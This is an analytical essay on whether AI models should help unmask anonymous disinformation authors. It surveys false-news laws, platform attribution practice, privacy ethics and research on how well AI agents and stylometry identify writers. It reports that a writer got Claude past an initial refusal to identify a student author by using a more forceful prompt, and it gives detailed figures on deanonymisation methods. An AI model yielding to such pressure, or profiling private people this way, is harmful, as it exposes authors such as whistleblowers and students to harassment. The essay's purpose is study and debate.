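- A Moscow court sentenced Andrei Soldatov, who has long reported on Russia's security services, to ten years in absentia for "false information" about the army, as Meduza's *Longtime chronicler of Russia’s security services, journalist Andrei Soldatov* (2026) reported in November.
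- Venezuela has held a reporter and a camera operator since April 2025 on charges that include "publishing false news". They had reported on rising crime.

The Venezuelan case comes from CPJ's *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive*, which found 330 journalists in prison worldwide on 1 December 2025. Sixty-one percent of them faced "anti-state" charges such as terrorism, so false-news laws are only one of the tools governments use. Still, Protothema's *imprisoned reporters globally approaches record high report says* (2018) reports that CPJ's count of journalists in prison for "false news" rose from nine in 2016 to 21 in 2017 and 28 in 2018.

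A more careful definition wouldn't solve this. In January 2025, Pakistan's Senate approved prison terms of up to three years for the "intentional" spread of false news, CPJ reported. Researchers define disinformation similarly, but the state's police and prosecutors would still decide whom to accuse.

People who favour naming have two good replies. The first is that most of these journalists published under their own names, so their cases don't show that unmasking put anyone in prison. The cases do show what a pseudonymous critic in Turkey or Myanmar could expect once the police had a name. The second is that people can check some claims without trusting any government. Anyone can find out whether a polling place is open, and a model could require that kind of evidence before helping. This would work for the polling-place account but badly for a post about military casualties, where the only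 official figures come from the army that wants to find the author. The argument from false-news laws is therefore a strong reason for a model not to take a user's word that something is disinformation, and a weaker reason to refuse when the falsehood is plain.

### A name cannot be taken back

A court can overturn a wrongful conviction, but nobody can reliably remove a name once it has spread online, and a correction may never reach the people who saw the accusation. Strangers also choose the punishment themselves, whether that is writing an angry post, calling the person's employer or turning up at the house, so someone who told one foolish lie may be treated the same as someone who lied for a living. Chaya Raichik's namesake received threats even though nobody had accused her of anything.

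Someone wrongly named as the person behind a pseudonym may find it hard to clear up the mistake. In 2026 John Carreyrou of *The New York Times* concluded that Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, was Adam Back, a British computer scientist. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* describes how Carreyrou tried computerised stylometry, found the results unsatisfactory, and turned to comparing vocabulary, hyphenation mistakes and British spellings more directly. Back denies being Nakamoto. If he is telling the truth, he has no obvious way to prove it, and people who believe Carreyrou's article may keep assuming that he controls a fortune in Bitcoin.

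Supporters of accountability point out that lies can do permanent damage too. A voter who stayed home because of a false post can't cast that vote later. Newspapers also print the names of people charged with crimes, knowing that some are innocent and that readers may overreact, and most of us accept this as part of having open courts.

The comparison with newspapers leaves out who controls the name. A newspaper's editors can hold a story, ask the person for a reply or leave out their street. A model that gives a name to a user in a private chat can't control what the user does with it. The user might pass it to the platform's safety team or post it next to a home address. Because exposure is permanent, it matters a great deal who receives the name, though permanence doesn't show that nobody should ever name an author. A chatbot often knows almost nothing about the person asking.

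### A tool that works on everyone

Liars are no easier to identify than honest people. A model that can identify who wrote the polling-place posts can also identify a nurse who anonymously reported unsafe conditions at her hospital. Its developers can't limit that ability to liars.

Investigators have noticed the problem in their own work. Skai.gr's *Όταν η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη καταργεί το δικαίωμα στην ανωνυμία* (2026) is a Greek version of a *Washington Post* essay by James Harkin, who directs the Centre for Investigative Journalism in London. Harkin writes about Daniela Klette, a member of the German terrorist group the Red Army Faction, who had been on the run for decades. Michael Colborne of Bellingcat ran her photograph from a wanted notice through several AI face-matching tools. They repeatedly matched it to a woman known as Claudia Ivone, a familiar figure in Berlin's capoeira scene.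 German police announced Klette's arrest in February 2024. The tools would have matched a photograph of a woman hiding from a violent husband just as readily. Harkin thinks that even before AI, some open-source work was simply surveillance on the pretext of public interest.

Governments have repeatedly asked for a "back door" in encryption, a deliberate weakness that would let only the authorities read encrypted messages. Kaye replied in his report that almost all technologists think such a weakness can't be reserved for the authorities, because anyone with enough skill can find and use it. Supporters of refusal likewise argue that if a model can unmask liars, people with worse motives will sooner or later use it too.

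The accountability side is right that the parallel is imperfect. Anyone who finds a weakness in encryption can use it, whereas an AI company can refuse some requests and allow others, check that an account belongs to a newsroom, keep records and ban people who abuse the service. These checks will sometimes fail, but the checks on police databases and credit files also fail sometimes, and few people conclude that nobody should use those. Supporters of a complete refusal have to show that the checks would fail so often, or so badly, that the harm to people like the nurse would outweigh the good of exposing people like the owner of Amuse. That depends on facts about error and misuse, which the argument from general ability doesn't include.

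### Whether anonymity is already lost

These arguments assume that there is still anonymity to protect. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper doubts that there will be for long, although she is "slightly fanatically" in favour of it. She points out that for most of American history, gay people like her could hardly have admitted under their own names how they lived. She would happily put up with Nazis and professional provocateurs in her replies if that let her hear the important things people would lose their jobs for saying.

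But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised Piper as the author of drafts she had never published, and she concluded: "Whatever goods anonymity ever offered us, we will have to do without them." She thought people who had published little under their own names were still safe, but she expected that to change. Within a year or two, a company might be able to paste a former employee's anonymous review into a model and learn who wrote it.

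Glyn Moody replied in Techdirt that the evidence so far was anecdotal and that identifying people by their style may not be reliable. Moody still expected the practice to spread, because it is quick, easy and cheap, and because people trust chatbots even when their output is nonsense. Widespread use of an unreliable tool should worry supporters of refusal even more than a perfect tool would, since it would expose some authors and get other people into trouble for things they never wrote.

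Piper predicted this development but said plainly that she didn't think it was good, and nothing in her article implies that AI companies ought to help it along. Being able to do something doesn't make it permissible. Locksmiths can open most front doors, but we still expect them to ask whose house it is. If Piper is right about where the technology is going, the rules about when to use it will matter more, because the difficulty of identifying anonymous writers will no longer protect them.

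A harder objection is that refusal might not achieve much. Piper mentions in a footnote that Claude was at first reluctant to identify who wrote a college application essay, because the writer appeared to be a student. She got past this with a slightly more forceful prompt. A government can put in far more effort than that, or run its own model without such restrictions. A small newsroom that follows the rules may lose the help, so on this view refusal mostly restrains the people who would have used the name responsibly.

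A refusal would also stop some people who wouldn't look for another way to identify the author. The neighbour with a grudge from the election-morning example has no staff and probably little patience, so he may give up if a chatbot refuses to help. Refusing may therefore preserve a good deal of practical obscurity, even if a determined person can get around it.

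## The case for exposing operations but restricting the naming of people

Supporters of the third position want AI models to help anyone trace an operation by finding the linked accounts, the shared servers, the firm that registered the websites and the government that hired the firm. They would let a model help name a particular person only under strict conditions. If an election official asked about the polling-place account, the model could reply that twenty other accounts had posted the same sentence and that all of them promoted one marketing company, but it wouldn't guess which employee wrote the sentence.

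The public usually needs little more than the organisation's name. Knowing only that, a platform can ban the firm, voters can discount its posts and reporters can ask who paid. Stopping there also helps protect many of the people the refusal side worries about, because they write alone. A nurse who reports unsafe conditions has no contractor or marketing firm behind her, so a model that names only organisations has little to reveal about her.

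### How companies attribute the operations they remove

Takedown reports already work largely this way. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published them since 2017 and now does so twice a year. The first of 2026 came out on 11 March, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The second, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), followed in August. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published similar reports since February 2024.

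Meta has a platform's account records, and OpenAI has its users' prompts. Operators are sometimes very open in their prompts, and several have asked ChatGPT to edit internal reports on their own campaigns. The examples below come from Meta's August report and three from OpenAI: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

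| Operation | What the company removed | Evidence it gave | Where the attribution stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Stop News" (OpenAI, October 2025) | A set of ChatGPT accounts | Content for the same fake news sites as in 2024, alongside adverts for Russian businesses | Russia; "consistent with" an unnamed marketing company |
| "Nine—emdash Line" (OpenAI, October 2025) | A small network of ChatGPT accounts | Posts resembling an older Chinese operation, but no technical link to it | China; "potentially affiliated" with a covert operation |
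| "Fish Food" (OpenAI, February 2026) | A set of ChatGPT accounts | Generated text that matched posts on the channels of Rybar, a Russian media network; business plans in Rybar's name | Rybar, by name |
| "Cyber special operations" (OpenAI, February 2026) | One ChatGPT account | The user's own status reports, which matched activity online | "An individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" |
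| "Data Center Bandwagon" (OpenAI, June 2026) | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts | Prompts in Chinese, VPNs, an uploaded strategy report | "Likely" staff of an unnamed private company with provincial government clients |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (OpenAI, June 2026) | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts | Police vocabulary in prompts; a user who called the accounts a "water army" | "Likely" China; no institution |
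| "Pulse" news brands (Meta, August 2026) | 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages, 4 Instagram accounts | Chains of redirects and location filters familiar from earlier campaigns | The Social Design Agency, a Russian firm, by name |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria (Meta, August 2026) | 72 Facebook accounts, 16 Instagram accounts | Fake journalists, scripted posting, undisclosed "links" | "A Ukrainian expat in Bulgaria" |

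None of these attributions names an individual operator. Their wording also varies with the evidence, although Microsoft uses a fixed scale and OpenAI's "likely" and "potentially" don't belong to one.

In October 2025, a user in Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI's investigators then found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The user also claimed that 300 people did this kind of work in one province. OpenAI did not publish the user's name or the province. The US Justice Department did name people in 2023, when it charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign to harass dissidents abroad.

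Another case in the February report helps explain why a company might hesitate to name someone. The operators of a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, produced articles on African politics, many of which appeared under the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. Investigators searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found nobody of that name. They found the photograph used for Godsin in a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian legal networking site. The operators may have stolen it, and OpenAI left out the student's name. Someone who ran the same search with a chatbot could easily have concluded that the student wrote the articles.

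Meta removes these networks because the people behind them coordinate using fake identities, whatever they post and whichever side they favour. The Ukrainian and Bulgarian network argued for supporting Ukraine's army, while most of the others in the August report came from Russia or Iran. Focusing on behaviour avoids much of the argument over who decides what counts as disinformation, since an investigator can check whether a "local" news site is local without judging its articles. But a rule about networks doesn't cover someone who lies from a single account.

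### The STOIC case

Meta's best-known attribution of a network to a company dates from May 2024. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) described a network of 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one Group and 32 Instagram accounts that Meta had removed. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens in the United States and Canada. They praised Israel's military actions in Gaza in comments on the Pages of news organisations and American lawmakers. Meta thought AI had probably written some of the comments, many of which were unrelated to the posts they answered.

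Meta began investigating after DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reported suspicious accounts on X. It "found links to STOIC", a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, banned the firm and sent it a cease and desist letter. Meta did not explain what the links were or name any of the firm's employees or clients.

Outsiders soon found evidence of their own. *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (Huo, 2024) describes how FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog, investigated five websites connected with the campaign. The sites shared an IP address, and their public source code referred to "stoico", the firm's web domain, and to a user of the coding site GitHub. Huo reported that the user's name resembled that of a STOIC co-founder but didn't print it.

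The *Honolulu Star-Advertiser*'s *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, identified the client as Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which had allocated about $2 million. The reporters relied on documents and four current and former ministry members. The ministry denied any involvement, and STOIC did not respond. A model searching public records couldn't have found this connection, because the evidence was in people's memories and private messages.

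Naming the firm was useful here. Meta's ban covered whoever worked for STOIC, and reporters had a starting point for asking who had hired it. The name of the person who typed the comments would have added little, especially as the campaign mostly failed. DiResta notes in *The AI propaganda bots are here* that real people largely did not engage with it. About 500 accounts followed its Facebook Pages.

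### Why companies hold back

In July 2018 Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts and declined to say who ran them. Stamos (2018), in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?*, gave the reasons. Alex Stamos, then the company's chief security officer, sorted the evidence into four kinds:

- **Political motives.** An investigator can compare an operation's apparent aims with a government's. Stamos thought Facebook shouldn't comment on these publicly, because it lacked the informants and intercepted messages that intelligence agencies have.
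- **Coordination.** A known account of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that Facebook blamed for much of the abuse around the 2016 US election, had administered one of the Pages. But genuine political groups had also interacted with the agency's content.
- **Methods.** Some of the accounts' techniques matched the agency's, but those techniques were public by then and anyone could copy them.
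- **Technical traces.** Facebook publishes an attribution when these give it high confidence. In this case they didn't.

Facebook passed its technical findings to American law enforcement, which had more information. It could remove the accounts without knowing who owned them because their behaviour had already broken its rules. In 2024, Meta also removed 1,326 Facebook accounts aimed at Moldova and Madagascar. Franklin and colleagues listed the accounts' origin as unknown.

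After leaving Facebook, Stamos gave less flattering reasons in First Draft's interview *Facebook's ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*. He said a wrong attribution is "a huge deal" for a platform, while a correct one brings it few benefits. Privacy laws also protect culprits. Facebook therefore had one standard of confidence for internal discussions and another for public statements. He also told journalists to ask whether a platform was keeping quiet to protect its revenue or its staff. Blaming Russia was easy, he said, because the big technology companies no longer had offices there, but blaming China or India was harder.

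That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't fit every case. OpenAI often attributes operations to China, where it doesn't offer its models. However, in its 2024 report, Meta tied one network to people associated with Bangladesh's ruling party and another to people in the youth wing of Croatia's ruling party.

OpenAI has been less cautious than Stamos about political motives. One of the two operations in its June 2026 report blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. X accounts apparently linked to the second operation falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI pointed out that these claims came during a dispute over American tariffs and after Chinese leaders had made AI a priority in their next five-year plan. This is close to the sort of inference Stamos thought companies should avoid, and OpenAI drew it about attacks on its own industry, from prompts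 that outsiders can't inspect. To its credit, OpenAI also reported that the campaigns had attracted almost no attention and that critics of data centres had legitimate concerns.

Caution matters even more for an AI model that works without a platform's records. Stamos described new analysts who find a Chinese IP address and suspect the Ministry of State Security, when the more likely explanation is a hacked, badly maintained Windows computer. He wanted people with no stake in the conclusion to challenge it. He also considered a shared Google Analytics code weak evidence that two sites have the same owner, because makers of fake news sites copy one another's templates, including the code. If a model makes that mistake about two networks, an analyst may waste a week, but the same mistake about two people may lead to one being blamed for the other's lies.

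### When passing on a name is appropriate

Many of the facts that identify a person are already public somewhere, so supporters of the middle position have to explain why passing them on can still be wrong. They can use the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in a 2004 article and developed in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Nissenbaum argues that each social setting has its own norms for information, and that people violate privacy when they pass information on in ways that break those norms. Describing how information is passed on requires specifying whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on, such as in confidence or under a court order.

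For example, a patient might tell a doctor in confidence about a drinking problem. The doctor would be wrong to tell the patient's employer the same fact, because both the recipient and the terms on which it was shared would have changed.

Methods of finding a name differ in whether they use public information in ways people would expect. Company registers list directors partly so that the public can see who is responsible for a firm, so a reporter who looks up the director of a propaganda contractor uses the register for roughly its intended purpose. Someone who identifies a stranger by combining their posts about a teaching job, a flooded street and a sister's wedding uses those posts in a way the stranger had no reason to expect, even though each one was public.

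The recipient also matters under the theory. An investigator might be right to send a suspected author's name to a platform's safety team, much as Facebook sent its technical findings to the police, but wrong to post it on X.

Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt, but because they can be bad, she accepts a new practice if it better serves the values and purposes of the setting. Knowing that a "local" news page belongs to a foreign contractor helps voters judge what they read, but knowing the name of the contractor's copywriter seldom does. The theory is less helpful when people in the same setting expect different things. For example, pseudonymous users of X expect to keep their names private, while their readers expect an account that claims to belong to a Texan veteran to really belong to one.

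In a 2016 analysis of doxing, David Douglas sets more definite conditions. He argues that revealing someone's identity may be justified when it exposes wrongdoing, such as deception, but the information must be necessary to show that the wrongdoing happened, and exposing it must be in the public interest. He considers it unjustified to publish anything more, particularly details that help people harass the person. These conditions could permit "deanonymizing" doxing while ruling out the home address that "targeting" doxing would add. An intimate fact of the "delegitimizing" kind would have to be evidence of the wrongdoing itself, which Byline Times's remark about Benjamin Tait's ancestry clearly is not.

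Two cases that Douglas discusses show how hard the conditions are to meet. In 2014 *Newsweek* named a California engineer as the inventor of Bitcoin and printed a photograph of his house. He denied being the inventor. Even if the magazine had found the right man, it would have exposed no wrongdoing, because inventing a currency under a pseudonym isn't wrong. In 2012 the website Gawker named the man who used the Reddit account Violentacrez to help run forums for sexualised pictures of teenage girls and of women photographed without their knowledge. This was serious wrongdoing, but anyone could already see it under the pseudonym. Naming him was necessary only if exposing wrongdoing includes making the wrongdoer answer for it.

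Disinformation raises the same difficulty. An official notice is enough to prove the polling-place posts false, and the author's name adds nothing to that proof. Lies about identity are different, because fully exposing a fake grassroots campaign requires revealing something about who runs it. Even then, a description like "a marketing firm in Tel Aviv" is usually enough. A personal name is necessary when the deception concerns that person, as when a mayor secretly runs accounts that praise the mayor. On this strict reading, Douglas's conditions would allow a model to help name fairly few people, most of them with some public role.

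### Problems with stopping at the organisation

People who favour naming individuals object that organisations can close or change their names while the same people carry on. Meta's August report provides some evidence for this. It describes spyware companies that came back under new names after sanctions or lawsuits. It also attributes one network to Russian individuals, some of whom Meta had previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, which shut down in 2023. A copywriter who leaves such a company can do the same work for the next one without anybody knowing.

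Naming people doesn't reliably stop an operation. Meta publicly tied the Social Design Agency to a large Russian campaign in 2022, and the US Treasury sanctioned the agency's founder by name in March 2024. The agency was still running campaigns in 2026. Supporters of the middle position can also say that punishing individuals is a job for prosecutors and sanctions officials, who have to show their evidence and can hear a defence.

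Authors with no organisation behind them are a harder problem. The X account Amuse had over a thousand times as many followers as STOIC's Facebook Pages. A rule that allowed only organisations to be named would expose a marketing firm that almost nobody read and protect an individual whom Elon Musk reposted. Read strictly, Douglas's conditions give little support for naming that individual either, since PolitiFact could show that the posts were false without doing so. Supporters could answer that anyone with that much influence has taken on a public role, so the public interest requires naming them. That seems sensible, but it concedes a good deal to the accountability side.

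Privacy advocates make the opposite complaint, that naming a small organisation can amount to naming a person. Tait was the only director of the company behind Mainstream, so if a model had named the company, a user could have found his name with one search. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* links operations to Digited Consulting, a firm in Benin, and DigitSol, a marketing firm in the United Arab Emirates with an office in Ghana. When a company has one or two directors, a user can simply ask the model who they are, and a refusal would seem pointless if their names were on a public register. One remedy is to treat a very small firm as an individual from the start, but this would also give people who spread disinformation a reason to set up very small firms.

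A description can identify someone without naming them. "A Ukrainian expat in Bulgaria" could be any of thousands of people, but Meta also publishes technical details of the operations it removes. DiResta points out that lists of accounts and domains can help smaller platforms find the same operators, but these lists could also help an amateur with an AI model identify the expat.

Even linking accounts without naming anyone isn't always safe. If the nurse has one anonymous account and another under her own name, a model that connects the two has identified her, although the user asked only about accounts. A question about an organisation can also come from a government looking for its critics. OpenAI banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese state, who had asked ChatGPT to identify who funded an X account critical of Beijing. A rule that only prohibited naming people in answers would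 have allowed that request.

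## How well AI systems can identify an author

All three positions depend partly on how well AI models can identify people. If a model can rarely work out who wrote something, a refusal hardly hinders investigators and protects few people, but if it usually can, the choice of rule affects almost everyone who posts under a made-up name. Several teams published tests in 2026 with some impressive results, but many of the people in those tests were programmers, academics or journalists who weren't trying very hard to hide.

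Researchers usually report a model's precision, the share of its identifications that are correct, and its recall, the share of all identifiable account owners that it names correctly. Suppose a model examines 100 anonymous accounts whose owners it could in principle identify. If it names an owner for 50 of them and gets 45 right, its precision is 90 percent and its recall is 45 percent. A model can usually raise its precision by giving no name when it is unsure, but its recall then falls.

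### Finding a name from what people post

Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's comments and removed names, usernames and web addresses. The researchers gave each summary to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and choose its own next steps, and asked it who the person was. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. That is 67 percent recall and 90 percent precision. Each profile cost $1 to $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall ranged from 25 to 52 percent and precision from 72 to 90 percent.

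The summaries still contained institutions, interests and even the names of people the user knew. A user who had mentioned a university and two former employers had given the agent most of what a CV would list. All 338 users had also published their real identities, so they weren't trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

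Their second test was more realistic. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues picked out 33 who had discussed their past research. The agent proposed a name for 11 of them and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine to be correct, though they couldn't fully verify this. Scientists have often published the projects they describe under their own names, and few people who write disinformation leave such a useful clue.

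An agent that uses a commercial search engine makes it hard to tell how much of the work the model did. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system with four separate stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads a user's posts and picks out details that could help to identify them, such as a job, a city or a habit of never using capital letters.
2. Search: software converts each set of details into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and shortlists the candidates whose numbers are closest.
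3. Reason: a model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and picks the likeliest, or none of them.
4. Calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each match, and the researchers discard any match below a chosen score.

In one study, an AI system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. At 99 percent precision, it found 45.1 percent of them. An older technique, which researchers first used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film ratings, found 0.1 percent. Most of the difference came from the AI system's reasoning stage, without which it found 4.4 percent.

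This test started with a known person and looked for their hidden account, the reverse of naming an anonymous author. An investigator with a suspect would want to do this, and so would an employer who wants to know what an employee says online.

Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90 percent precision, it was 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent with 89,000. If the trend continues, it would be around 45 percent with a million, although nobody has tested that.

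The system matched far more users when they had revealed more. In another experiment, it tried to match Reddit users' comments in a large film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions about films. At 99 percent precision, it matched 2.8 percent of users. At 90 percent precision, it matched 3.1 percent of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had discussed ten or more. When the researchers split users' whole Reddit histories into two parts a year apart, the system matched about a third of users at 99 percent precision.

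All these headline figures apply only when the true author is among the candidates, which someone investigating a disinformation account can't count on. On the other hand, Lermen and colleagues used models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since replaced these with stronger models, which would probably do better on the same tests.

### Knowing a lot about someone without knowing their name

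A model can infer a great deal about an anonymous person without identifying them. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AutoProfiler, a system with separate AI agents for planning, collecting posts, inferring personal details and resolving contradictions. It inferred an average of 86 facts per person from the posts of active Reddit users. For example, a comment about choosing a car could reveal the writer's height.

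Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these inferences. The system had rated 98 percent of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, and the researchers agreed with all of those. They could judge whether the posts supported each inference, but not whether the users had told the truth. The result may not carry over to disinformation, because the operator of a fake persona invents personal details that most people discussing cars on Reddit have little reason to lie about, such as their height.

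Fewer than 5 percent of the Reddit users had disclosed anything that identified them outright. Du and colleagues entered the inferred details of the ten who looked most identifiable into LinkedIn's search filters, which left fewer than five candidates for each. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender narrowed the search to a single profile. Users who wrote about sensitive matters tended to reveal less about who they were, so some of the people with the most to lose may be harder than average to find.

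The system did much better with famous people. Du and colleagues masked the names, places and organisations in tweets by verified users, had AutoProfiler build profiles from what remained, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to name each person. GPT-4 identified 92 percent correctly, but it had been told that the person was a well-known public figure, which rules out nearly everyone. The system's speed and low cost may be more useful to an investigator. Each profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while a person would take roughly an hour.

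### AI agents against private investigators

The best comparison with human experts comes from *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's agent starts with a person's real name and finds as much as it can about them from sources anyone can query online. The comparison therefore measures general skill at open-source investigation better than skill at identifying anonymous authors, but the two tasks need many of the same searches.

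Three private investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, on subjects such as their families, relationships and homes. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the investigators spent about four hours on the task and got 55 percent right, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched their accuracy for $16, and got 78 percent right with a budget of $70. The Russian security news site SecurityLab adds that the agent correctly answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could, although they were allowed to use paid databases and AI tools.

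Seven people is a small sample, and the rules also barred the investigators from interviewing witnesses or visiting places, which are part of their usual work. The ban on interviews matters for disinformation because human sources sometimes know who is responsible, as they did in the STOIC case.

Paleka and colleagues also had the agent write a dossier on each of about 140 volunteers, at a cost of around $100 apiece. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words. The 89 volunteers who read theirs and completed a questionnaire rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate of the time a person would have needed for the same work was 30 hours. Nearly all found at least one mistake. The researchers examined 20 dossiers closely and found that about 3 percent of the statements were false. In one error, the agent took a family's cat, which had a Facebook page, to be a volunteer's sister.

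Some of the agent's discoveries required ingenuity. It inferred time zones from records programmers leave when they save changes to their code. It worked out one man's home address from a family email domain that abbreviated the street name and included the house number. It also found an anonymous social media account that one volunteer had used for years.

A small experiment planted false clues about a volunteer, including an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements and a changed birth year and home town on social media. According to 爱范儿, the agent noticed that someone was deliberately obscuring the facts. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and it increased the agent's spending by just 5 percent. This is encouraging for investigators, but the experiment involved only one person and a light disguise. The agent also knew the volunteer's real name, so it could compare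 the false clues with true records, which someone investigating an anonymous account may not have.

### Recognising a writer's style

The systems described so far rely mainly on what people write about. A model may also recognise an author's writing style, which could expose someone who never mentions a job or a city.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified Piper as the author of an unpublished column from 125 words of it. ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different well-known writer. Claude needed about 500 words to identify Piper from part of a fantasy novel, a genre Piper had never published in. A friend of Piper's ran the tests on his own computer and got the same result, which makes it less likely that the model was using information from Piper's account.

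The models' reasons for their answers were often nonsense. Claude defended one correct answer by saying that a 1940s film comedy is famously popular among effective altruists, which Piper doubted. An investigator couldn't use an explanation like that to check the answer.

Claude couldn't identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names, though some of its wrong guesses were other members of the same social circle. Piper took this as a sign that people absorb the style of their social groups. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills drew a less alarming conclusion, that Piper is the best-known writer in a particular style and the model names Piper when given text in that style. Claude couldn't identify Mills, who had blogged for more than ten years, from a complete published post, even though the pasted text accidentally included the blog's title.

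Both writers tried only a few passages, and neither measured an error rate. Their results are reasonably consistent, since a model needs signed writing for comparison. A copywriter at a propaganda contractor may never have published anything under their own name. If the copywriter imitates a famous commentator, the model might name the commentator as the author.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports a more systematic test, using news articles with known authors. Its system measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, then gives the measurements to a language model, which judges whether two texts have the same author. The measurements mattered, because when the model had only a few samples and no measurements, it kept deciding that the articles had different authors.

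The system was fairly good at checking a single suspect. Given 500 samples of the suspect's work, it achieved an F1 score of 0.827 on a test in which the suspect had written half the articles. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1. The score fell to 0.595 with three suspects and to 0.363 with ten.

The system was poor at finding an author without a suspect. When it searched the web to list 20 possible authors, the list included the right one only 1.2 percent of the time, and the full system never got the answer right. With a prepared database of journalists and their work, the list included the right author 78.1 percent of the time, but the system's top guess was still correct in only 7.8 percent of cases. News articles are a hard test because editors push everyone towards a similar style. Even so, stylometry will probably be more useful to investigators for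 testing a suspicion than for finding a suspect.

Zhang and Zhang also had an AI model rewrite the articles in two versions, one by paraphrasing them and the other by following advice, based on the system's reasoning, about which habits revealed the author.

| Task | Original text | Simple AI paraphrase | Rewrite designed to hide the author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check one suspect (F1 score) | 0.827 | 0.762 | 0.561 |
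| Find the author without a suspect (right name among top three guesses) | 15.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

The designed rewrite made the check on a suspect almost useless, since the weakest methods in the study scored about 0.5. A plain paraphrase protected suspects much less, probably because it kept much of the original sentence structure.

The American government is paying for research both on identifying who wrote a text and on disguising a writer's style. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, supports work at the University of Southern California through its HIATUS programme. In April 2024 USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, reported that the project had accurately identified who wrote 350-word English documents, but it gave no error rate. The team hoped to extend this to Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and to texts as short as tweets. It was also developing software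 to help writers mask their style. Elizabeth Boschee, who leads the work, expected progress in identifying writers to force progress in masking style, and vice versa.

### Who wrote as Q

The search for the person behind QAnon is the closest thing to a real test on disinformation. QAnon is a conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous posts signed "Q", whose writer claimed to be a military insider. By 2022 there were several theories about who Q was, including that a small group shared the account.

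In *Who could be behind QAnon?* (2023), Cafiero and Camps compared Q's posts with public writing by 13 people connected to the movement. For each person, they trained a program on sequences of three characters, which reflect punctuation, word endings and common short words and so depend less on the topic than whole words do. Cafiero and Camps then went through Q's posts chronologically, 1,000 words at a time, and recorded whose writing each stretch most resembled.

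Q's early posts looked most like the work of Paul Furber, whom NBC reporters had earlier named as one of three people responsible for QAnon's success. Over the first few months, Furber's style faded and Ron Watkins's grew stronger. Watkins operated a website where Q began posting in 2018.

The Swiss company OrphAnalytics independently reached much the same conclusion in *QAnon* (2021), working with six suspects. Its analysts observed that Q combined short sentences with complex words, and that Watkins came closest to this pattern. They thought Furber was a likely co-author in the first period. They also warned against expecting a perfect match, because Q's clipped, artificial posts were so unlike the suspects' ordinary writing.

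Furber and Watkins both deny writing as Q, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in AlterNet's *'Linguistics detectives' claim they've confirmed the identity of QAnon's founders* (2022). The Decoder reported that Furber has accused Watkins of taking over Q's identity. The question of who wrote as Q had some public importance by then because Watkins was running for Congress in Arizona. He acknowledged that much of his early support came from the QAnon movement, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Who is behind QAnon?*, a reprint of the same *Times* report.

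Cafiero and Camps told the *Times* that their software had correctly identified Furber's writing in 98 percent of tests and Watkins's in 99 percent, according to Engadget's *QAnon founder may have been identified thanks to machine learning*. The Swiss team put its accuracy at 93 percent. Tests of this kind use writing whose author the researchers already know, so the 99 percent score shows how well the software recognises Watkins's known work, not how likely he is to have written Q's posts. If the real author wasn't among the 13 candidates, the software would still have picked the one whose writing was closest. Cafiero and Camps make their conclusion conditional on Q being one of their candidates.

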